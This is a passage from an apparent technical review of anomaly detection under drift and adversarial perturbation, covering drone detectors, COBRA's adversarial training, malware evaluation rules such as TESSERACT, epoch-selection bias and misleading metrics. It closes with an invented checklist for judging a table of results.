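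Four of the "unseen" classes (vultures, airships, cranes and jeeps) were also in the encoders' pretraining data. The researchers reply that this exposure can't have helped much, because cranes and jeeps still had lower scores than the CIFAR-10 classes. That is a fair answer for cranes and jeeps, but the exposure may have helped with vultures and airships.

### The drone detectors under attack

The researchers first tried the attack that Ilyas and colleagues had used, which limits the total change across the picture to 0.25, but it was not effective. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255, a common limit for small images, was only mildly effective. The table shows average precision for retrieving drones under a much stronger attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.25.

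| Anomaly class | Chance | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNetB0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (seen) | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.264 | 0.484 |
| Bald eagles (seen) | 0.355 | 0.424 | 0.370 | 0.568 |
| Airliners (seen) | 0.344 | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Airships | 0.236 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 0.482 |
| Cranes | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.284 | 0.470 |
| Jeeps | 0.245 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.494 |
| Low-resolution aeroplanes | 0.250 | 0.314 | 0.346 | 0.516 |
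| Low-resolution birds | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.511 |
| Low-resolution trucks | 0.250 | 0.335 | 0.370 | 0.511 |
| All anomaly classes together | 0.035 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.173 |

On seen birds, the attack lowered EfficientNetB0's score from 0.966 to 0.264, which is almost exactly chance. The ranking became nearly random rather than reversed, since putting every bird ahead of every drone would have scored 0.14.

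Training on an anomaly class did not visibly protect the detectors from attack. Under attack, ResNet18 scored 0.23 above chance on birds, which it had trained on, and 0.25 above chance on jeeps, which it had not. EfficientNetB0 did slightly better on trucks, which it had never trained on, than on birds. In this experiment, drift lowered the detectors' scores on unaltered pictures but made little difference to how far above chance they scored under attack.

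The strength of the attack limits what can be concluded from this result. Its bound of 0.25 is 16 times the usual 4/255. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, that is enough to turn every mid-toned area of a photograph a uniform grey, so the perturbation is no longer small and could change the picture's meaning. Lau and colleagues suggest that one-class detectors may need stronger attacks because their task is easier than sorting pictures into many classes.

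The attack may also have been inefficient at the smaller bound of 4/255, because the reported step size of 0.1 is more than six times as large. Steps of that size move almost every pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so it never takes a value in between. An attack with smaller steps might have found successful perturbations that this one missed.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

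To support their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each picture in a training set so that a classifier mislabelled it, for example labelling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the perturbed pictures with these wrong labels. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the new classifier had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the assigned classes.

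Lau and colleagues adapted this test to drones. They gave each picture a random label, "drone" or "not drone", and perturbed the picture until the original detector output that label. Because the labels were random, only the perturbations predicted them, and rotors and wings no longer did. They then trained new detectors on the relabelled pictures and tested them on both relabelled pictures held back from training and the original test set.

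| Encoder | Relabelled pictures, bounds of 0.25 and 0.5 (chance 0.5) | Original pictures, bound of 0.5 (chance 0.035) | Original pictures, bound of 0.25 (chance 0.035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Almost perfect | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Chance | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| ResNet18 | Almost perfect | 0.039 | 0.042 |

The researchers conclude that the non-robust features in EfficientNetB0 were useless for the task, unlike those in MobileNetV3 and ResNet18. Encoder size did not predict whether these features would be useful, since they were useful in both the smallest and the largest encoder. Resistance to attack did not predict it either, since those two encoders differed greatly in robustness, with MobileNetV3 much less robust than ResNet18. On this view, training sometimes gives a detector features that make it easier to attack without helping it recognise drones.

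However, the test on relabelled pictures is weak evidence of usefulness. An almost perfect score shows that the attack leaves one recognisable pattern for "drone" and another for "not drone". Those patterns may have nothing to do with real drones, just as a watermark can identify a photographer without showing what is in the picture. All three encoders scored close to chance on the original pictures, which is the test Ilyas and colleagues relied on.

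EfficientNetB0's result may also come from a failure in training. With the bound of 0.5, its average precision on the original pictures equalled chance to three decimal places in every class, with no variation between runs. A detector that gives every picture the same score would produce this pattern. The relabelled pictures may have contained nothing to learn, or training may have failed for another reason.

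### Why the drone result is different

The size of the perturbations is one likely reason. Perturbations of 0.25 or 0.5 may produce strong artificial patterns that mask any faint natural ones. On the original pictures, overall performance improved as the bound got smaller. With the usual bound of 4/255, the ResNet18 detector trained on relabelled pictures scored 0.496 on birds, about twice chance, although EfficientNetB0 scored only 0.268. The ResNet18 result is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues found.

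The drone experiment also had fewer training pictures, 656 compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the main data set in the original experiment. The drone encoders had learned their features for another task, classifying ImageNet photographs. According to Lau and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) showed that non-robust features transfer poorly from one task to another. A texture that separates two breeds of dog may be useless for finding drones, but the encoder remains sensitive to it.

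Some perturbations may not use features of the data at all, but instead exploit blind spots in one particular trained network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these blind spots "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To identify the bugs, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and average their outputs. If a perturbation changes this average as much as a real change of class would, it has altered features that all the copies rely on; if the average hardly changes, the perturbation has exploited a bug.

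Slight rotations, crops and colour changes usually undid bugs, the perturbations that didn't fool the other copies of the network. The network went back to the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas pictures with ordinary PGD perturbations kept their false label about 95% of the time after the same changes.

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the relabelled-picture result for ordinary perturbations, but training on bugs alone did not generalise to normal test pictures. Bugs could therefore explain why the drone detectors learned so little from relabelled data. The effect of perturbation size doesn't fit this explanation well, though. In ordinary networks, Crawford's team found many bugs among weak perturbations and mostly real features among strong ones, whereas the drone detectors learned least from the strongest perturbations. Nobody has applied the four-copy test to the drone detectors,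 so it is not known whether bugs are the cause.

### Adversarial training needs anomalies

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks each training item and teaches the model to label the altered version correctly. In place of the ordinary average loss, it minimises

E[ max over allowed δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ)) ]

Training a detector to withstand small adversarial perturbations requires examples of both normal items and anomalies. If a developer has only normal items, the training teaches the detector to accept slightly altered versions of them. The detector can do this most easily by enlarging the region it accepts, which also lets in more anomalies. To teach it that an altered anomaly is still an anomaly, the developer has to supply known kinds of anomaly, data from outside sources, or artificial anomalies.

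The defence is therefore also vulnerable to drift. In the one-feature example, the attacker can push normal items up by 0.5 and known anomalies down by 0.5. The best boundary between the two shifted groups is still 2, halfway between 0.5 and 3.5. Adversarial training therefore leaves the two-class classifier unchanged, and the classifier still misses almost every anomaly centred on −4.

Mirzaei and colleagues avoid outside data because they argue it can bias a detector towards particular anomalies. Their system, COBRA, makes its own anomalies by distorting normal pictures with at least two transformations, such as cutting a picture into tiles and shuffling them, rotating it or pasting a patch into the wrong place. Some distorted pictures still look normal, such as a rotated picture of a good screw. COBRA therefore estimates how likely each distorted picture is to be normal, and keeps distorting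 it until its likelihood falls below the lowest 5% of normal items.

That filter addresses a weakness in methods that learn from a few labelled anomalies. In tests with deliberate labelling errors, Yao and colleagues found that labelling normal items as anomalous harmed these methods much more than labelling anomalies as normal.

COBRA then trains on pairs of pictures while attacking them. An ordinary contrastive loss pushes any two different pictures apart, including two good bottles, which doesn't help separate good bottles from bad ones. COBRA adds a term that pushes each normal picture away from its own distorted version. On MVTec, the collection of photographs of intact and damaged products, this raised AUROC from 0.764 to 0.837 on unaltered pictures and from 0.587 to 0.682 under attack. Adding a simple classification loss raised the figures to 0.891 and 0.751.

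### Clean and attacked scores on unseen defects

COBRA trains only on normal pictures and distorted versions it makes of them, so every real anomaly in its tests belongs to an unseen class. Mirzaei and colleagues used attacks of 1,000 steps from ten random starting points, with a perturbation bound of 2/255 for large pictures and 4/255 for small ones. The table gives AUROC on MVTec and the average AUROC over ten other image collections. PatchCore and Transformaly train without attacks, and the other three methods use adversarial training.

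| Detector | MVTec, clean | MVTec, attacked | Ten other sets, clean | Ten other sets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.072 | 0.759 | 0.031 |
| Transformaly | 0.885 | 0.022 | 0.881 | 0.041 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.636 | 0.244 | 0.658 | 0.343 |
| ZARND | 0.716 | 0.301 | 0.804 | 0.397 |
| COBRA | 0.891 | 0.751 | 0.841 | 0.658 |

PatchCore was almost perfect on unaltered pictures of unseen defects, but under attack it scored the normal picture as more anomalous than the defective one in 93% of pairs. The perturbations were bounded by 2/255, about a thirtieth of the bound used against the drone detectors. One-class detectors are therefore not generally hard to attack. The drone detectors may have had unusual protection, or the attack on them may have been poor, but the two studies differ too much to tell which.

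COBRA was by far the most robust detector on average, but some of its figures can't be true worst-case results. Under attack, its AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.849 on carpets and from 0.928 to 0.964 on handwritten digits. An attacker can always leave the pictures unchanged, so a fully successful attack never raises the AUROC. Either the attack failed in these cases or the figures contain an error. Capping the carpet result at 0.607 would lower COBRA's average on MVTec under attack from 0.751 to about 0.735, still far ahead of the other detectors.

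The results also varied widely between products. Under attack, COBRA scored 0.995 on metal grids, 0.532 on pills and 0.364 on screws, so a factory that makes screws could not rely on the average score.

Replacing COBRA's distortions with other artificial anomalies made the effect of drift obvious. Each cell gives the AUROC without an attack, then with one.

| Artificial anomalies in training | Industrial products (MVTec) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) |
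|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 → 0.108 | 0.786 → 0.503 |
| Rotated pictures | 0.614 → 0.129 | 0.829 → 0.607 |
| Pictures with pasted patches | 0.862 → 0.708 | 0.694 → 0.538 |
| COBRA's distortions | 0.891 → 0.751 | 0.837 → 0.623 |

Adversarial training with rotated pictures as artificial anomalies worked well on CIFAR-10, where the real anomalies are other kinds of object. It gave almost no robustness on the industrial products in MVTec, where the AUROC under attack was 0.129. Pasted patches match the real anomalies in MVTec better because they resemble small defects, and the same training with patches gave an AUROC of 0.708 under attack.

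### Newer work on networks and patients

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) trained network intrusion detectors on normal traffic, ordinary attacks and perturbed attacks, each with its own label. The average success rate of the perturbations fell from 0.56 to 0.25, and balanced accuracy on the robustness test rose from 0.79 to 0.82. Part of the gain may come from adding the third label, since the original detectors had only two. The improvement was uneven and depended on which perturbations the training included. Adversarial training can therefore have its own version of the drift problem when attacks use perturbation methods that were not in the training data.

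*ROAST* (2026) takes a more selective approach to training detectors that monitor medical data. It simulates attacks on each patient's data and groups the patients by how vulnerable they are. It then trains the detectors on normal data and perturbed examples from the less vulnerable patients only. The idea is that these examples lie close to the edge of the normal class and have a clear structure, so they sharpen the boundary without causing many false alarms. The study reports better detection of attacks with 72% to 93% fewer training samples on its three data sets. However, all its artificial anomalies come from simulated evasion, so it is unclear whether a method designed to detect altered readings would also detect a new kind of fault.

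### Does robustness help with new kinds of anomaly?

There is a good argument that making a detector less sensitive to small perturbations should make it worse at detecting anomalies. *Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection* (2021) compared image representations and found that detectors tended to work better when their scores reacted more strongly to small changes in the input. The proposed reason is that normal data vary very little in some directions, so even a slight departure in one of them suggests an anomaly.

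Suppose one measurement of good bottles has a standard deviation of 0.01 millimetres. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can then flag any bottle more than 0.026 millimetres from the average, so it catches a faulty bottle that is off by 0.05. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% even if someone shifts the measurements by up to 0.03 millimetres, the developer has to raise the limit to 0.056. The detector then misses the faulty bottle even when nobody interferes. Making a detector robust to small perturbations can therefore make it miss new kinds of anomaly that differ only slightly from normal data.

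We can't conclude from the correlation in that study that sensitivity causes better detection, since good representations may differ in other ways too. COBRA allows a more direct comparison. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced its adversarial training with ordinary training and kept the rest, average AUROC on unaltered pictures rose from 0.841 to 0.907. All the anomalies were unseen, so robustness to perturbation came with a drop of 6.6 percentage points on new kinds of anomaly. The drop seems to come from the attacks in training. COBRA's artificial anomalies, by contrast, improved scores on both unaltered and attacked pictures in all four collections where the researchers also tested the detector without them.

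Other evidence shows little connection between adversarial robustness and the ability to cope with drift. Malware classifiers trained against evasion resisted simulated attackers almost completely but gained little protection from ordinary drift. Among the three drone detectors, ResNet18 was the most robust and also coped fairly well with drift, but EfficientNetB0 coped better with low-resolution pictures than MobileNetV3 and was no more robust overall. Three encoders are too few to establish a pattern, and Lau and colleagues didn't use adversarial training on any of them.

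The harm to detection of unaltered anomalies is best documented for images, and how much it matters depends on whether anyone is likely to attack. A security company may accept a loss of several points on unaltered anomalies to stop its detector's ranking from collapsing under attack. Nobody is perturbing the photographs in a bottle factory, so the developer there would do better to train on the artificial anomalies without the attacks.

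## How generalisation to unseen anomalies is measured

Researchers test whether a detector can recognise new kinds of anomaly by leaving some known kinds out of the training data and treating them as new, because they have no examples of anomalies that don't exist yet. The results depend heavily on which kinds they leave out and how they choose the detector's settings.

### Withholding anomaly classes

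The simplest protocol needs a data set with several labelled anomaly classes. Researchers withhold one or more of these classes, train on normal data and the remaining classes, and test on fresh normal items and the withheld classes. They repeat this with other classes withheld, because a single choice may happen to be easy. Some researchers leave the seen classes out of the test, as Liang and colleagues did with defects in machine parts.

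A stricter version, like the "hard" protocol in open-set detection, takes all its labelled anomalies from one class. Each class is used in turn, so a data set with eight anomaly classes needs eight rounds of training. This imitates the situation of a developer who has just started and has examples of only one kind of anomaly. It is a harsh test for a company that has collected many kinds over the years.

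Both versions simulate the sudden arrival of a new kind of anomaly, but they don't test known kinds that change gradually. The withheld class also often comes from the same camera or laboratory as the training data, which a real new anomaly might not. Its novelty also depends on how the classes were defined. Two malware families that share most of their code count as separate classes, but a detector trained on one may easily recognise the other.

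### Splitting by date

If the data is dated, researchers can train a detector on everything from before a certain day and test it on everything after. The test set then contains all the forms of adversarial drift that occurred after that day, in the proportions in which they occurred. The normal class also changes over the same period, so adversarial drift may cause only part of any drop in performance.

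*AndroTruth* (2025) used the same malware families before and after each date split, so new families could not explain a drop in performance. Classifiers that identify a file's family still did much worse than they had with a random split. Changes within known families probably explain some of the drop, although the date splits may also have left less data for training.

None of these protocols includes an attacker who reacts to the detector being tested. In a date split, malware authors wrote the files to evade the security products of their day, not a detector that researchers may have trained years later. Good results on recorded anomalies therefore probably overstate how well a detector will do against attackers who can test their files on it, unless researchers also simulate such attacks, as Biggio and colleagues did with spam.

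### The TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing malware detectors:

1. Every training item is older than every test item.
2. In each test period, the malicious and harmless items come from the same span of time.
3. The share of malware in the test is close to its share in real use.

A random split breaks the first rule and gives the detector training examples of nearly every family in the test. Using harmless apps that are newer than the malicious ones breaks the second rule, and a detector can then tell them apart by looking for recently introduced Android functions. Too much malware in the test breaks the third rule and raises precision, because fewer harmless apps are left to cause false alarms.

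The researchers applied the rules to two published detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN describes each app by a long list of yes-or-no features and separates malware from benign apps with a linear boundary. MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others. The table gives F1 scores for tests in which malware made up the same share of the training and testing data.

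| Split | Malware | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% (realistic) | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The original MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. With 90% malware, even splitting the data by date hardly lowered the scores, but F1 means little at that ratio because a detector that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a detection rate of 1 and so an F1 of 0.95. Under realistic conditions, most of the drop in F1 came from missed malware. MaMaDroid's monthly detection rate averaged 20%, and its precision averaged 77%.

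To summarise performance over N months, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under time (AUT) from the monthly scores f₁ to f_N:

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, give an AUT of 0.6. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. The best scores in the original papers would have put MaMaDroid first. DREBIN beat the neural network in the first few months, which the AUT doesn't show, so a company that retrains often might still prefer DREBIN.

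Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 Android apps from five years and added tests on Windows programs and PDF files, where the drift was weaker. The rules don't cover attackers who react. Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as an artificial worst case of drift and leave them as an open problem.

### Differences that remain under the rules

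Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android data sets that both follow the rules and cover 2014 to 2018. All five detectors they tested had consistently higher F1 scores on one of the two.

Labelling is one possible reason that one data set was easier than the other. In the easier set, an app counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, while the other set required four. The higher threshold leaves out malware that few products flag, which may include the newest kinds.

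Test results also depend on where the apps come from. Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. F1 was 0.90 on a test set drawn the same way, but 0.08 when the malware came from Google Play and the harmless apps from other markets, so DREBIN had mostly learned to recognise an app's market.

The choice of training year can change which detector looks best. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of the harder data set and tested them on the next. MalScan had an AUT between 0.42 and 0.53 on the first three splits, well behind DREBIN's 0.63 to 0.75. On the last split, MalScan reached 0.83 and beat every other detector. Chow and colleagues recommend averaging the AUT over several splits and reporting how much it varies.

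### Choosing settings without unseen anomalies

Every detector has settings that training doesn't determine, such as how long to train. Developers normally choose them with a validation set, but in supervised anomaly detection this set contains only seen anomaly classes. Researchers who withhold some classes have labels for them, so they can compute the test score after every epoch (one round of training) and report the highest, which a developer can't do for future anomalies. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes this practice as tuning a model to the test period.

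Reporting the highest score from any training epoch inflates a result even if the detector doesn't improve during training. Suppose its AUROC fluctuates around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 400 epochs with independent scores, the highest would average about 0.86. Neighbouring epochs give similar scores, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward.

With a date split, researchers can use the last part of the training period to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a plan to do this with the final weeks of training data. The plan also includes a random split of the same files, to measure how much random splitting would inflate the results.

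Pendlebury and colleagues held back four of their twelve training months to choose the share of malware in the training data. This raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 without using test labels. When a data set has no dates but at least three anomaly classes, researchers can train on one class, validate on another and test on a third, although settings that suit one new class may not suit the next.

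### An audit of two selection rules

In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of epoch affects published comparisons. They studied detectors that look for anomalies in graphs, such as fraudulent accounts in a payment network. Before the relevant runs, they recorded 40 predictions and the result that would disprove each one. Seventeen were correct, 12 were false, and the other 11 had mixed outcomes or dropped out of the analysis.

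The researchers compared two published methods, DEMO and NSReg, with their own, OUTPOST. They trained all three for 400 epochs on the same data, with ten random seeds. Each anomaly class served in turn as the seen class. The training set had 50 anomalies from that class and 5% of the normal items, and the validation set had 30 more of those anomalies and another 1% of the normal items. Everything else went into the test set.

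Hossain and colleagues scored every run twice, once at the epoch with the best test score and once at the epoch with the best validation AUROC. The table gives the average AUROC on the seven graphs where all three methods could run.

| Graph | DEMO, best on test | NSReg, best on test | OUTPOST, best on test | DEMO, validation | NSReg, validation | OUTPOST, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
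| Photo products | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.870 | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
| Computer products | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Computer scientists | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| Research papers | 0.618 | 0.653 | 0.623 | 0.604 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
| Yelp | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.743 |
| Amazon | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.942 |
| T-Finance | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.916 | 0.895 |

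When the researchers chose the training epoch by performance on the test set, OUTPOST and NSReg each led on three graphs and DEMO led on one. When they used the validation set instead, NSReg led on five, OUTPOST on two and DEMO on none. This change moved DEMO from first to last on the photo products graph, although its difference from OUTPOST was within the noise under both selection rules. On the computer products graph, OUTPOST led NSReg by 0.014 under one rule and trailed it by 0.014 under the other.

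Choosing OUTPOST's epoch on the test set raised its AUROC by 0.045 to 0.080 on the first three graphs. OUTPOST typically differed from the other methods by only 0.014, so on these graphs the choice of epoch affected AUROC more than the choice of method. The increase was larger when the researchers counted only unseen anomaly classes, and reached 0.178 on photo products.

On Yelp, Amazon and T-Finance, choosing on the test set added only 0.002 to 0.014. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the real fraud in these three graphs. The anomalies in the other graphs are ordinary minority classes, such as a small product category, that researchers have relabelled as anomalous.

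Another possible explanation is that each fraud graph has only one anomaly class, so the validation set represents the test anomalies much better than it does when unseen classes are present. The graph of research papers counts somewhat against this explanation, because it has unseen classes but gained only 0.017. The researchers acknowledge that three fraud graphs are too few to separate the possible causes.

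OUTPOST trains its detector partly on the detector's own confident guesses about unlabelled items. Removing this step lowered AUROC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the three graphs with relabelled classes. On the fraud graphs, it raised AUROC slightly on two and made no significant difference on the third. Anyone who tested only on relabelled classes would therefore have concluded that the step was essential.

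Copying scores from earlier papers caused further errors. When Hossain and colleagues ran NSReg themselves, its AUROC was 0.037 to 0.097 higher than the published score on each of the four graphs that had one. DEMO's AUROC in their runs was 0.066 lower than published on one graph and 0.020 higher on another.

### Choosing a model with unlabelled data

In *AUCp*, Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose a model without labelled anomalies, and test it on medical images. They treat every image in an unlabelled mix of normal and abnormal images as abnormal, and calculate the AUROC against a set of known normal images. They call this score AUCp and pick the version of the model that scores highest.

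AUCp relates to the true AUROC through the formula that Kumagai and colleagues used to train a detector on unlabelled data. If a share π of the unlabelled set is anomalous, that share of the comparisons averages the true AUROC. The rest compare two normal items and average ½ if the detector treats known and new normal items alike, so

AUCp = π · AUROC + (1 − π) · ½

and solving for the AUROC gives the correction

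AUROC = ½ + (AUCp − ½) / π

In one of Siddiquee and colleagues' tests, the unlabelled set contained brain scans of 268 people with Alzheimer's disease and 385 healthy people, so π was 0.41. A perfect detector would have an AUCp of 0.705 on this set, and an AUCp of 0.62 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.79.

Siddiquee and colleagues state that AUCp is very close to the true AUROC when many normal items are known. Their proof compares the assumed labels with the true ones. If k of the n normal items are in the unlabelled set, they calculate an agreement of 1 − k/n, or 1 − k/2n if ties count as half. Both values approach 1 as n grows.

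AUCp and AUROC can differ even when the labels agree. With a million known healthy brains, the unlabelled set would still be 59% healthy, and a perfect detector would have an AUCp of 0.705. This doesn't affect the choice between models, because π is the same for all of them and a higher AUROC gives a higher AUCp. But AUCp should be corrected before it is reported as an estimate of performance.

The method can also pick a bad model. If a model has memorised its normal training images and gives every new image a higher score, its AUCp is a perfect 1. Siddiquee and colleagues argue that this can't happen when the training images are numerous and representative. A developer can reduce the risk by calculating AUCp with normal images held back from training, but this doesn't help with normality shift.

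Like Kumagai and colleagues' method, AUCp is unreliable when anomalies are rare, and it can help only once the unlabelled data contains the new anomalies. In the researchers' tests, however, it chose better detectors than the usual criterion for their type of model, which is how realistic the generated images look.

### Scores that hide failures

A pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each anomaly class, weighted by how common the class is in the test data. If floods make up 90% of the attacks and score 0.99, and data theft makes up 10% and scores 0.50, the pooled AUROC is 0.94. Only the separate scores show that the detector is no better than chance at detecting data theft.

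Average precision is hard to compare between test sets because its chance level is the proportion of anomalies, which varies. Hossain and colleagues tested OUTPOST on two graphs of research papers. AUROC was similar, at 0.623 and 0.593, but average precision was 0.305 on the first and 0.010 on the second. Anomalies made up between 12% and 20% of the first graph and about 0.3% of the second. Average precision was therefore about 1.5 to 2.5 times chance on the first graph and about three times chance on the second.

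AUROC can also favour the worse detector when a team can tolerate very few false alarms. Suppose one detector ranks 60% of attacks above all normal traffic and the rest at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Another ranks every attack above 90% of normal traffic but below the remaining 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 60% of attacks and the second catches none.

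A high AUROC doesn't mean that a threshold chosen in advance will work. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If normal items score 0.2, known anomalies 0.8 and new anomalies 0.4, the AUROC is 1 for both kinds of anomaly. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches all the known anomalies and none of the new ones. Researchers should therefore set the threshold before the test and report the detection and false alarm rates it gives.

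A withheld class may already be in an encoder's pretraining data, as four were in the drone experiment. Researchers can avoid this by training the encoder themselves without the withheld classes, or by testing on kinds of anomaly that first appeared after the pretraining data were collected.

### A checklist for a result table

Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper compares a new network monitor with an older one. Both were trained on normal traffic and password-guessing attacks. The test contains 10,000 normal flows and 1,000 attacks of three other kinds. The paper reports that the new monitor scores higher, 0.958 to 0.935. These scores come from one run of each monitor, and the old monitor's training epoch was chosen on validation data.

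| Measure | Old monitor | New monitor, best epoch on test | New monitor, best epoch on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all attacks | 0.935 | 0.958 | 0.932 |
| AUROC, floods (800) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, scans (150) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, data theft (50) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Data theft caught at 0.1% false alarms | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| Average precision, all attacks | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

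1. Are the test attacks really new? Neither monitor trained on labelled examples of them. If either uses a pretrained encoder, the reader should also check its pretraining data.
2. Did the researchers use the test attacks to choose the epoch? They did for the score of 0.958. The fair comparison is 0.932 with 0.935.
3. Is that difference larger than the noise? One run can't show this, and even five may not be enough. In the paired test that Hossain and colleagues used, the smallest possible p-value with n runs is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.0625 for five.
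4. Does the pooled score hide a failure? Floods make up 80% of the attacks and dominate the average. On data theft, the new monitor does worse than chance.
5. Is the false alarm rate realistic? On a network with 1,000,000 normal events a day, 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms, which may already be too many. At that rate, the new monitor catches no data theft.
6. What is chance for average precision? It is 1,000/11,000, or 0.09. A score of 0.85 from another paper would not be comparable if half of that paper's test items were attacks.
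7. Does the test include later traffic or attackers who react? The table mentions neither, so it applies only to recorded attacks. For those, the new monitor is better at ranking floods, but a company worried about data theft should keep the old one.
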